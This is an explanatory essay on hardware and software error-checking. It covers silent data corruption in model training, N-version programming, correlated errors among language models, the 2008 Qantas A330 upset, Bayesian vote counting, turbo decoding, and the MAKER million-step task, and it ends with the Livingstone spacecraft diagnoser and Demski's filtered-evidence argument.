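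For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC only monitors how much the numbers grow or shrink through four of the model's layers. Each GPU processes different text, so their results are never identical. The system therefore compares the change on each GPU with the median change on the others, and raises an alarm if the gap is unusually large compared with recent gaps. After an alarm from either check, it discards the step's gradients and repeats the step.

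The researchers had to choose the alarm threshold by experiment. On a version of Meta's Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the lowest threshold caught all 96 test faults but raised false alarms on 16.5% of healthy steps. A threshold 1.5 times as high reduced false alarms to 1.5%, but caught only 85% of faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers and 35% of those that corrupted ten. The final threshold, 2.5 times the lowest, caught the same faults and raised no false alarms in that test. In longer runs on two models, it raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps.

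The backward pass needs a different method because faults there do similar damage wherever they occur. Most gradients are very small numbers, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping a 0 makes the number larger. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, for example, has a 0 in exponent bit 4, so a flip there would multiply it by 65,536. After scaling, the gradient is 2⁻⁵ and has a 1 in that position, so the same flip would divide it by 65,536. A corrupted gradient that is far too small does little harm. Scaling can't protect the highest exponent bit, which is 0 in every number smaller than 2.

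The main tests injected 813 faults into each training run of the Llama model and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, perplexity rose by 4.0 and 5.4 in unprotected training but stayed almost unchanged with TrainSDC. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down, while TrainSDC limited the increase in perplexity to about 0.17. TrainSDC slowed fault-free training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen, compared with 7.65% and 36.7% for a checksum method for attention.

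The system achieved this even though its forward checks caught only 71% of the forward faults on Llama and 63% on Qwen. The checks caught every fault in the queries and keys but missed many in the attention weights. For the smaller faults, most of the benefit came from scaling the gradients, which on its own limited the rise in perplexity to 0.07 and 0.25.

These figures apply only to transient faults, because the repeated steps ran with the faults switched off, as in Altenbernd and colleagues' tests. A permanent defect could cause a common-cause failure by corrupting both computations of a query in the same way, so that their fingerprints match.

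### Separately written programs

Using different hardware for each copy removes that problem, but any mistake in the software remains in every copy. One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. The case for it depends on the programs failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million test cases. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of an extensively tested reference program.

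Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But more than one program failed in 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would give about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. One program failed 323 times, and each time a program from the other university failed too. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, several programmers who had to test whether three points lie on a straight line overlooked the case in which the angle they form is 180° instead of 0°.

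In Knight and Leveson's data, an average program failed about 700 times in a million cases. In an average group of three, at least two programs failed together about 37 times, so voting would have reduced failures by a factor of about 19. A designer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have expected about one failure in a million cases, and so would have underestimated the failure rate more than thirtyfold.

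The result comes from one problem and from programs of at most about 1,000 lines, mostly written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that it might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful. Supporters of the method objected so strongly that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson suggested that people make mistakes in the same places, without talking to each other, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. This explanation is plausible for other software too.

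*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical software needs. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion cases, and confirming that rate would take tens of billions of tests. Independence is easier to defend for parts that wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes it as generally accepted for that type of hardware failure, but not for design mistakes.

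### Votes between language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with this. Designers can also have several models answer the same question and take the majority answer. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

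*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing the members of a panel with better models may therefore make each answer more reliable while making the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

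This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by taking the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and measuring the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This share is closer to what a designer of a two-model check needs to know, because it is the proportion of errors that comparing the answers would miss.

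Shared errors made voting much less accurate in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models had each been right on only 75% of the questions and had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

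Averaging numerical forecasts has the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging multiplies the variance of the error by

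r + (1 − r)/n.

With r = 0.77 and n = 3, the factor is 0.85, so three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models can't reduce the factor below 0.77.

These studies measure mistakes of knowledge and judgement, not arithmetic errors caused by faulty hardware. Running three different models on separate chips could still protect well against a defective chip, because a hardware error in one model is unlikely to make it give the same wrong answer as the others. It protects much less well against a question that misleads all three.

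### A bad value that passed the filter

Aircraft designers have used redundancy for decades, and accident investigators publish reports on its failures. Knight and Leveson mention a crash in which one vibration disabled all three parts of a redundant system. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes a case in which the redundant parts kept working but a false reading still got through.

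On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, marked as valid. Some were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle is too large, the wings lose lift, so the flight computers push the nose down.

For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units' values, which a single false value can't distort much. The angle of attack was an exception because two of the three sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, those two could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. To avoid this common-cause failure, the designers had the computers average the left sensor and one of the right ones, and added a filter:

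- If either value was too far from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If the deviation lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.
- After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the median.

A single false spike had no effect. But the unit sent one spike that ended within a second, then another that was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The left value was 50.6° and the right one 2.3°, so the computers accepted their average, about 26°, and pitched the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

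The aircraft had three primary flight computers, and each had two separate channels that checked each other. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but from the same specification. Both channels used the same filter and accepted the same false value. They detected a discrepancy once the dive had begun, because they sampled the data at slightly different times. The first computer then transferred control to others with the same filter, and less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again.

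ATSB found no other case of this in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft, so by that standard the original redundancy had worked extremely well. Airbus redesigned the filter. It had also considered the possibility that two units would send similar false values at the same time, in which case the filter would have rejected the correct unit and used the other two. Airbus judged such a double failure "extremely improbable", but that estimate is sound only if nothing is likely to disturb both units at once.

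## Error-checking as a form of probabilistic reasoning

On the Qantas flight, the computers averaged two sensor values that were 48° apart, and the average alone did not show that they disagreed. Comparing redundant results also shows how far to trust them, and a designer has to decide how much of that information to pass to the part of the system that uses the result.

Demski's dogmatist agrees with Jeffrey that error-checking is part of rational reasoning. He says that every checking procedure he knows of also fits the classical Bayesian framework, but Jeffrey isn't convinced.

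### What a vote is worth

Suppose a computation has a yes-or-no result, both answers are equally probable beforehand, and each run is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A run that returns "yes" is then nine times as probable if the true answer is "yes" as if it is "no". Each "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9, and each "no" divides them by 9. After any number of runs,

odds on the leading answer = 9ᵈ,

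where d is the number of votes by which it leads. A 2–1 vote has a lead of one, so the winner has odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. That is no better than a single run. A 3–0 vote gives odds of 729 to 1, or 0.9986.

The majority of three runs is right 97.2% of the time overall. If the voter passes on only the winner, the core system has to use that figure for every vote. But 27 of the 28 wrong majorities expected in 1,000 votes come from 2–1 splits, so leaving out the split discards the information needed to separate doubtful results from safe ones.

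A plain majority vote also depends on assumptions that a designer may not have noticed. Suppose three runs are each right 90% of the time. If the true answer is "yes" only one time in ten, the odds of "yes" start at 1 to 9, and a 2–1 vote for "yes" only makes them even. If instead two machines that are right 80% of the time outvote one that is right 99% of the time, their agreement favors their answer by 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, but the single machine's vote favors the other answer by 99 to 1, so the outvoted machine is right with probability 0.86. Faults can also be shared. If one case in 100 has a cause that makes all three of the 90% runs wrong, the probability that a 3–0 vote is right falls from 0.9986 to 0.985.

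Jeffrey is therefore right that a voter does part of the reasoning, because it uses prior odds and an observation model even if its designer never wrote them down. The calculation is still ordinary conditioning on the value that each run returned, as the dogmatist says.

The dogmatist admits he has no theory of logical uncertainty, which leaves one gap in his position. Classical probability theory gives every mathematical truth probability 1, so a reasoner that fully obeyed it could never be uncertain about the result of a calculation. A designer outside the machine can avoid this problem by treating the answer as an unknown bit and counting how often such calculations come out "yes". But a core system needs a theory of logical uncertainty if it is to assign probabilities to the results of its own unfinished calculations.

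### Hard and soft decisions

Like the designer of a voter, an engineer designing a radio link must choose whether a lower level passes up one definite value, called a hard decision, or a value along with its confidence in that value, called a soft decision. In an example from MIT's lecture notes *Viterbi Decoding of Convolutional Codes* (2012), the sender represents each bit by a signal of 0 or 1 volt, and noise disturbs the signal on the way. A receiver that makes hard decisions compares each voltage with a threshold of 0.5 volts, so it treats 0.500001 volts and 0.999999 volts alike as "1", although the second is much stronger evidence that the sender sent a 1.

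This can change the answer. Suppose the sender transmits one bit three times, and bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.39 volts makes each hard decision wrong 10% of the time. The receiver measures 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05 volts. Hard decisions turn these into 1, 1 and 0, which is a 2–1 vote for "1" and gives it a probability of 0.90. A soft decoder keeps the voltages and adds up the squares of their distances from what the sender would have transmitted:

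- if the bit was 1, 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.95² = 1.265;
- if the bit was 0, 0.55² + 0.60² + 0.05² = 0.665.

With this type of noise, the logarithm of the likelihood falls in proportion to that sum, so the bit value with the smaller sum is more likely. The probability that the bit was 0 is about 0.88, because the two votes for "1" were barely above the threshold, while the vote for "0" was almost exactly at the value expected for a 0. The hard decoder correctly treats the winner of a 2–1 vote as right 90% of the time on average, but it has no way to distinguish this case, where the winner is probably wrong, from the others.

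Real links rarely repeat each bit. Many use a convolutional code, in which the sender transmits parity bits calculated from overlapping stretches of the message. The Viterbi algorithm finds the message most likely to have produced the received signal. According to MIT's notes, it counts mismatched bits after hard decisions and adds up squared distances after soft ones, but otherwise works the same way.

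On satellite and space links, the standard estimate is that hard decisions lose about 2 decibels, so the transmitter needs about 58% more power to achieve the same error rate. If the receiver distinguishes eight voltage levels instead of two, using three bits per symbol instead of one, the loss falls below 0.25 decibels, or about 6% more power. A rough indication of confidence therefore recovers most of the loss, and the receiver doesn't need to pass on exact voltages.

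The Viterbi algorithm itself discards many candidate messages without risk of dropping the most likely one. The next parity bits depend only on the next message bit and the encoder's state, which consists of the last few message bits. If two candidate messages lead to the same state, any later signal affects both equally, so the decoder can drop the less likely one at once. An encoder that remembers six bits has 64 states, so the decoder needs to keep only 64 candidates, even though the number of possible messages doubles with every bit. A hard decision does no harm if no later signal could reverse it, but the 0.5-volt threshold does harm because it settles each bit before the decoder has looked at the others.

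### Components that exchange likelihoods

When several components refine one another's results, a soft decision can also return to the component that made it and be counted as new evidence. Belief propagation, Pearl's method for calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network, has a rule to prevent this. Each variable sends its neighbours messages made of likelihoods, and the message to any one neighbour depends only on the messages from the others.

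For example, suppose a parity check requires three bits x, y and z to contain an even number of 1s. The measured voltage for x favours 1 by 4 to 1. Other evidence gives y a probability of 0.9 of being 1, and z a probability of 0.2. The check requires x to be 1 if y and z differ, which has probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The check's message to x is therefore virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. The odds that x is 1 become 4 × 2.85 = 11.4 to 1, a probability of 0.92.

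Turbo codes, which date from 1993, are decoded by passing probabilities between two decoders. The sender adds two sets of parity bits to the message, the second calculated from a shuffled copy of it. The receiver has a decoder for each set, which estimates the probability that each bit is 0 or 1. McEliece, MacKay and Cheng (1998), in *Turbo Decoding as an Instance of Pearl's "Belief Propagation" Algorithm*, write a decoder's belief about each bit as a product of three terms: the evidence from the bit's own signal, the prior probability, and what the parity bits imply given the evidence about the other bits. Each decoder passes on only the last term, called extrinsic, and the other decoder uses it as its prior.

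Suppose the first decoder has reached the odds of 11.4 to 1 above, and the second decoder's parity bits favour x = 1 by 3 to 1. The second decoder also uses the voltage for x, which contributes a ratio of 4. If it receives only the extrinsic ratio of 2.85 from the first decoder, it correctly computes odds of 4 × 2.85 × 3, or about 34 to 1. If it received the whole 11.4, it would count the voltage twice and compute odds of about 137 to 1.

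In a network without loops, this rule prevents all double counting, and belief propagation gives exactly the same probabilities as conditioning on all the evidence at once. It also takes far less computation than summing over every combination of values. But a turbo code's network has loops. The first decoder's output for one bit affects the second decoder's output for another, which then affects the first decoder's estimate of the original bit. McEliece and colleagues note that turbo decoding was nearly optimal in many experiments, although nobody had satisfactorily explained why and researchers had found cases in which the beliefs never settled.

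In the dialogue, Jeffrey describes a belief network as a group of experts who communicate with one another, while the dogmatist describes belief propagation as an efficient way to do ordinary Bayesian arithmetic. An engineer could hold either view and build the same decoder. If the network has no loops, the dogmatist's description is complete, because the messages are only intermediate steps in a single conditioning calculation. When there are loops, the decoder only approximates conditioning, and Jeffrey's description is closer to what the components do.

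### Running a computation until one answer leads

Jeffrey proposed re-running a computation when confidence in it matters, instead of a fixed number of times. One way to make this precise is to have the machine repeat the computation until one answer leads by two votes. If each run is right 90% of the time, the first two runs agree with probability 0.81 (both right) + 0.01 (both wrong) = 0.82, and the machine stops. If they disagree, the vote is tied and the process starts again. The average number of runs is 2/0.82 = 2.44, and the final answer is right with probability 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%.

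| Rule | Average runs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 90% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 97.2% |
| Lead of two | 2.44 | 98.8% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 99.1% |
| Majority of seven | 7 | 99.7% |
| Lead of three | 3.74 | 99.9% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the fixed vote, because a machine can skip the third run when the first two agree. A majority of three then takes only 2.18 runs on average. Waiting for a lead of two takes about a quarter of a run more but cuts the error rate from 2.8% to 1.2%. The flexible rule does better because it uses its extra runs on the doubtful cases.

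This rule is an instance of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test collects observations one at a time until the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses reaches an upper or lower limit. No other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. Here, a lead of two corresponds to a limit of 9² = 81 to 1.

The limit can depend on what is at stake, as Jeffrey suggests. If a wrong answer is as bad as 10 extra runs, a single run is best. If it is as bad as 100 extra runs, the best rule is to wait until one answer leads by two. If it is as bad as 1,000, waiting for a lead of three is slightly better than waiting for a lead of four.

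Waiting for a lead also solves the problem with voters that report only the winning answer. Every answer now has the same odds of being correct, 81 to 1, so the core system doesn't need the vote counts. However, the computation time becomes unpredictable, with about 3% of computations needing more than four runs and about 1 in 5,000 needing more than ten. A flight computer with a fixed deadline would need to cap the number of runs, and some answers would then again be less reliable than others.

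### A million steps with a language model

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule of this kind to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed with more than five or six disks.

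Their system, MAKER, made a separate request to a language model for every move. Each request contained the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which the system used in the next request. For each step, MAKER collected answers until one led every other by k votes. If the correct answer has probability p and all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case, the correct one wins with probability

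pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing s steps without an error is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power s. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong. A system that takes a single answer per step has practically no chance of finishing more than a million steps correctly. If it requires a lead of k = 2 before accepting an answer, it has a 35% chance, and with k = 3 it has a 99.9% chance. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so k = 4 would be enough for a billion.

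MAKER used k = 3 with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only the minimum of three answers. Asking for one move at a time was essential to keeping the cost down. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it gets all 100 moves in a sequence right only 37% of the time, so a vote on whole sequences would take far more attempts to settle.

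The formula assumes that errors are independent. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But a test of this size could miss a shared error that affects 3 steps in 10,000, and the full task would contain about 300 such steps.

The full run did show shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. When the researchers counted every answer they could interpret, this happened much more often. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time. If errors were independent, such an answer would still deserve about a third of a normal vote, because the logarithm of its odds of being right (9 to 1) is about a third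 of the logarithm of a normal answer's odds (999 to 1). Discarding long answers is safer when they tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

One step took 18 votes. In sample answers for the two wrong candidates, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and chose the same illegal move. It then wrote down a different position in each, so they were counted as different answers. The correct answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers collected more samples. On a step where the model preferred a wrong answer, more votes would make that answer more likely to win. If the correct answer had a probability of 0.4 against a single rival, and the vote ended when one answer led by three, the correct answer would win only 23% of the time.

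The result shows that voting can keep a long computation correct when each step has one exact answer and the model usually finds it. The researchers supplied the strategy and acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. In early tests, a version that also divides up the task multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without errors and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit ones. Tasks whose steps have no single correct wording would need a way to recognise equivalent answers, which could also make mistakes.

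### Checking the final result

A few lines of code that checked moves against the puzzle's rules could have rejected the illegal move without any vote. Saltzer, Reed and Clark made a general case for such checks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). They argued that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the application that uses the result. Lower levels of a system can provide a partial version, but only to improve performance.

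The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return wrong data, the software may make a mistake while copying between areas of memory, the processor may make a transient error, the network may damage or lose packets, and either computer may crash. Strengthening every stage separately would require all the software involved to be correct. Instead, the designer can store a checksum with the original file. After the receiving computer has written the file to its disk, it reads the file back and recalculates the checksum. If the two checksums don't match, the program tries again. This catches errors from any stage, including stages the designer didn't think of. The program would need this check even if the network were perfectly reliable, because the other stages could still fail.

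At M.I.T., gateway computers connected several local networks, and each link between gateways had its own checksum. Programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. A file of 100,000 bytes had roughly a 10% chance of damage each time it passed through. Source files of an operating system passed through repeatedly, and their owners eventually had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

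Error-correcting memory leaves the same gap in a core system because it doesn't check the processor's arithmetic. Duplicate processors do check it, but they miss other faults, such as the compiler bug that affected Anthropic's models on working chips. Users noticed that problem in the models' answers, which was an end-to-end check, but a slow one that required users to receive bad answers first.

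The argument is harder to apply to beliefs than to files, because there is no original to compare a belief with. One option is to repeat the whole update from the logged readings, on another machine with separately written software, and compare the final probabilities. Another is to test the beliefs against later facts. If the core system assigned high pressure a probability of 0.69 on 1,000 occasions, a technician should find high pressure on about 690 of them. If she finds it on 400, there is a fault in the hardware, the program or the observation model, although the count doesn't show which. This check depends on what the probabilities mean, so a voter that only compares bits can't do it. This favours Jeffrey, because at least part of the error-checking belongs at the level of the beliefs.

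The same applies to actions. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a receipt for a delivered message is of little use to an application that depends on the recipient acting on it. If the core system orders a relief valve to open, a receipt from the valve's controller shows only that the order arrived. A reading from a position sensor on the valve, or a drop in pressure, is much better evidence that it opened.

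Relying on a final check alone can require too many retries, though. Suppose a program sends a 1,000-packet file over a network that loses one packet in 100. If it checked only the complete file, it would need about 23,000 attempts on average before every packet arrived. If the lower level reduced losses to one packet in a million, the first attempt would succeed 99.9% of the time. Saltzer and colleagues accept lower-level checks for this reason, and conclude that the lower levels should be reliable enough to keep retries rare but needn't be perfect. In the Towers of Hanoi, a system that checked only the final position would restart for ever. Voting at each step makes finishing feasible, and replaying all the moves under the puzzle's rules would establish that the solution is correct.

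### When to pass confidence upward

The dogmatist wants a well-defined boundary because it seems like good engineering. Saltzer and colleagues recognise the same consideration in debates about networks, where designers value a reliable stream of data, in order and without duplicates, because it is easy to build on. Passing a confidence figure up to the next layer makes an interface harder to use. Every program that receives the figure has to know whether it is a likelihood ratio or a finished probability, and has to use it sensibly. Programs that don't need the figure still bear the overhead. A wrong figure can also do more harm than none. For example, a voter that reports 0.9986 when shared faults make the true value 0.985 understates the chance of error by a factor of about ten.

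A clean interface doesn't suit every application either. In a telephone conversation over a network, a lower level that delivers only perfect data delays the speech while it waits for damaged packets to be resent. Saltzer and colleagues think it better to deliver slightly damaged packets on time, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. For a recorded message, accuracy matters more than speed, because a short delay does no harm and the listener can't ask the speaker to repeat anything. They therefore describe their argument as a guideline and "not an absolute rule".

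Confidence is worth passing up only if it could change what the higher level does. Suppose three runs vote on whether to open the relief valve, a wrong decision costs 100 units, and the system can call a technician for 5 units instead of deciding. If it sees only the winner, its chance of error is always 2.8%, so it always acts, at an average cost of 2.8. If it also sees whether the vote was unanimous, it acts on 3–0 votes and calls the technician after 2–1 votes, where the chance of error is 10%. The average cost falls to

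0.001 × 100 + 0.27 × 5 = 1.45.

One additional bit nearly halves the cost. But if the technician costs 12 units, the system should act even on a split vote, so the extra bit has no value unless the system has another use for it.

A voter can provide this information and keep a clean interface by passing up the vote count instead of a probability. "The vote was 3–0" is a definite message, so the core system can be certain that it arrived, as the dogmatist wants, and use an observation model to decide how strongly the votes support the result. If engineers later find that the three copies share a defect, the core system can use its log to recalculate that support. It couldn't do this with a stored probability of 0.9986, because that figure doesn't show how the copies voted.

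Even a count of votes isn't worth recording for a single arithmetic operation. At the error rates that Meta's training logs imply, almost every multiplication on a working chip deserves the same near-certainty, and a confidence that never varies can't affect a decision. Radio signals, image classifiers and language models vary much more from one output to the next, so the extra bits needed to record confidence are more useful there.

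## Modelling hardware failure inside the reasoner

A core system that receives vote counts and decides how far to trust them is already reasoning about its own hardware. The dogmatist says it should not also reason about faults inside the core, because that would be intractable. He might mean any of three things, only some of which are problems of computing time: that there are too many possible faults to consider, that the system could never learn which ones it has, or that a faulty machine can't diagnose itself.

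### The number of possible faults

A core system usually needs only the probability that its final result is wrong, not which of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of error occurred in n operations. If each operation fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about np when np is small. For 10¹⁵ operations and an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ per operation, this is about 1 in 100,000.

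Real errors are concentrated on a few defective chips, so the designer can keep the model small by giving each chip one variable for its condition, as the conditioning core did for the switch. Eight chips, each healthy or defective, have only 2⁸ = 256 joint states.

The number of possible states grows quickly as a model becomes more detailed. If each of n components has M modes (ways of working or failing), there are Mⁿ joint states. For 100 components with one normal mode and four ways to fail, that is about 8 × 10⁶⁹. But nearly all of these states involve dozens of simultaneous faults. If each component fails independently with probability 0.001, the 79,601 states with at most two faults have a total probability of 99.98%. A program can start with the most probable states and consider others only when the readings rule those out.

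Exact calculation becomes much harder when a continuous quantity depends on the modes. Suppose a processor's temperature changes at a rate that depends on its cooling fan, which has five modes, and the core system estimates the temperature with a Kalman filter. For each sequence of fan modes, the filter produces a single bell curve. But the fan can change mode at every step, so there are 5ᵀ possible sequences after T steps (about 95 trillion after 20 steps), and each generally produces a different curve.

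The program can't use the Viterbi decoder's shortcut of dropping the less likely of two histories that reach the same state. Two histories that end in the same fan mode can still imply different temperatures, so dropping either would lose information.

Engineers use approximations instead. A program can delete the least probable histories, follow a random sample of them, or replace several bell curves with one that has the same average and spread. If it keeps one merged curve for each current fan mode, it needs five curves at every step. The program may discard a history that later evidence would have supported, such as a fault that first looked improbable. The intractability claim is right about exact inference in large models, but it doesn't rule out a rough model.

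### A program that diagnosed its spacecraft

NASA has flown a program that reasoned about failures in the spacecraft it ran on. The program, Livingstone, was the diagnosis and repair component of Remote Agent, an AI system that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for several days in May 1999. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) describes the design.

The programmers gave Livingstone a model of each component as a set of modes. A valve, for example, is normally open or closed, but it can become stuck in either position. Each mode has constraints on behaviour, such as no flow in or out of a closed valve. Commands move a component between its normal modes, and each type of failure has a probability. The models are also linked, so a valve can respond to a command only if the electronic driver that sends it is on.

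Livingstone used the commands sent to the hardware to predict what the sensors should show. In an example from Northwestern University's *Remote Agent*, the spacecraft should be sending a radio signal through a particular power unit, so that unit should be drawing power. If it isn't, the model's explanation is that the unit has broken.

When a prediction failed, Livingstone looked for the most probable explanation. Suppose the spacecraft has ordered a valve to open, but a sensor shows no flow. Then "the driver is on", "the valve opened" and "the sensor works" can't all be true. The program can rule out every joint state that contains all three, whatever the rest of the spacecraft is doing, and search only states that change at least one. If the driver fails with probability 0.01, the sensor with 0.002 and the valve with 0.001, it checks for a driver failure first. It can then recommend the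 easiest repair, such as resetting the driver, and use the next readings to check whether that worked.

Muscettola and colleagues were answering critics who thought such reasoning was too slow. Mathematicians had shown that many simple-looking deduction problems are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Some AI researchers had concluded that a system that must react fast shouldn't use deduction at all. But later experiments showed that hard cases were surprisingly rare.

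The designers also kept their problem simple. Software monitors turned continuous measurements into a few categories, which avoided the growing number of bell curves. The models had few feedback loops, so a fast but limited form of inference was enough. The designers saw working out a response to every combination of failures in advance as the intractable option, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the mission. Williams (1996), an earlier paper on Livingstone, also describes a system that makes significant deductions between sensing and response.

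*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that Remote Agent met all its objectives in flight despite a couple of bugs. The faults it had to handle were simulated. It commanded the ion engine, the camera, the navigation and attitude control systems, and a set of power switches. That list doesn't include the processor that ran Livingstone. The experiment is good evidence that a program can diagnose the devices around it in time to act, but not that it can diagnose the chip it runs on.

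No spacecraft project went on to use Livingstone in regular operations, according to *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, a cost-benefit analysis by people who had worked on its flights. They knew of no project that had adopted any other system of this type, and they attributed this disappointing result to mistaken assumptions about how much value automatic diagnosis would add to a mission. A designer who shows that a core system could model its own hardware would still have to show that the model is worth building.

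### Learning which faults exist

Engineers can list the ways a valve fails, but a list of the ways a processor can silently go wrong is likely to be incomplete. A Bayesian reasoner that relies on such a list may leave out the true hypothesis, and the classical guarantees that its predictions will eventually become accurate apply only if it gives the true hypothesis a starting probability above zero.

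A reader suggested that the core system could condition on "my program received this message" and let its model account for every fault in between. Demski objected that the model would then have to describe all of those faults explicitly, and that the guarantee would apply only if the world were smaller than the reasoner's model of it. A core system can't meet this condition for its own hardware, because a complete description of the computer would include the model stored inside it.

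Suppose a chip always gets one kind of multiplication wrong, and that kind makes up 1 in 1,000 of its calculations. The core system only considers hypotheses in which errors occur at random, at various rates. The more evidence it gets, the surer it becomes that errors occur at random at a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is the right average rate but the wrong model. When it repeats one of the bad multiplications as a check, it gives the second attempt a 99.9% chance of being right, but that attempt is always wrong.

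Readers of Demski's dialogue suggested adding a hypothesis that the reasoner's assumptions are wrong, and he agreed that calculations of this kind could supplement ordinary updating. Suppose the core system gives this catch-all a probability of 0.001 and compares ten of its results with another machine's. Its specific model predicts that each comparison will match with probability 0.999, while the catch-all gives a match and a mismatch equal chances. If two of the ten fail to match, the likelihood ratio in favour of the catch-all is

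0.5¹⁰ / (0.001² × 0.999⁸) ≈ 984,

which raises its probability from 0.001 to about one half. The core system now has good reason to doubt its model, although the catch-all doesn't suggest a better one.

Error logs also undercount hardware faults, because they contain only the errors that some check detected. The log alone doesn't show what fraction of errors the checks catch. Five logged errors probably mean about ten in total if the checks catch half of all errors, and about 500 if they catch 1 in 100.

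The standard Bayesian remedy for such filtered evidence is to condition on the fact that the log shows five errors, using a model of how errors get into the log. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* argues that this can be extraordinarily difficult, even when the process that selects the evidence is easy to predict from one moment to the next. He imagines a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker, and he argues that no Bayesian listener can meet all of these conditions:

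- The listener gives some probability to the speaker working through any list of statements that a program could generate.
- The listener considers the speaker honest, so X has probability 1 given that the speaker claims X.
- The probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program can compute the listener's probabilities.

Demski labels this a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and sketches a proof. Suppose the speaker seems to be listing every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. After enough statements, the listener may be more than 50% confident that the speaker is doing this. The listener must then give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those the speaker hasn't reached, and the negation of every theorem a probability below 50%. A program that could compute these probabilities could use them to separate the theorems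 from the statements that the axioms refute, which no program can do.

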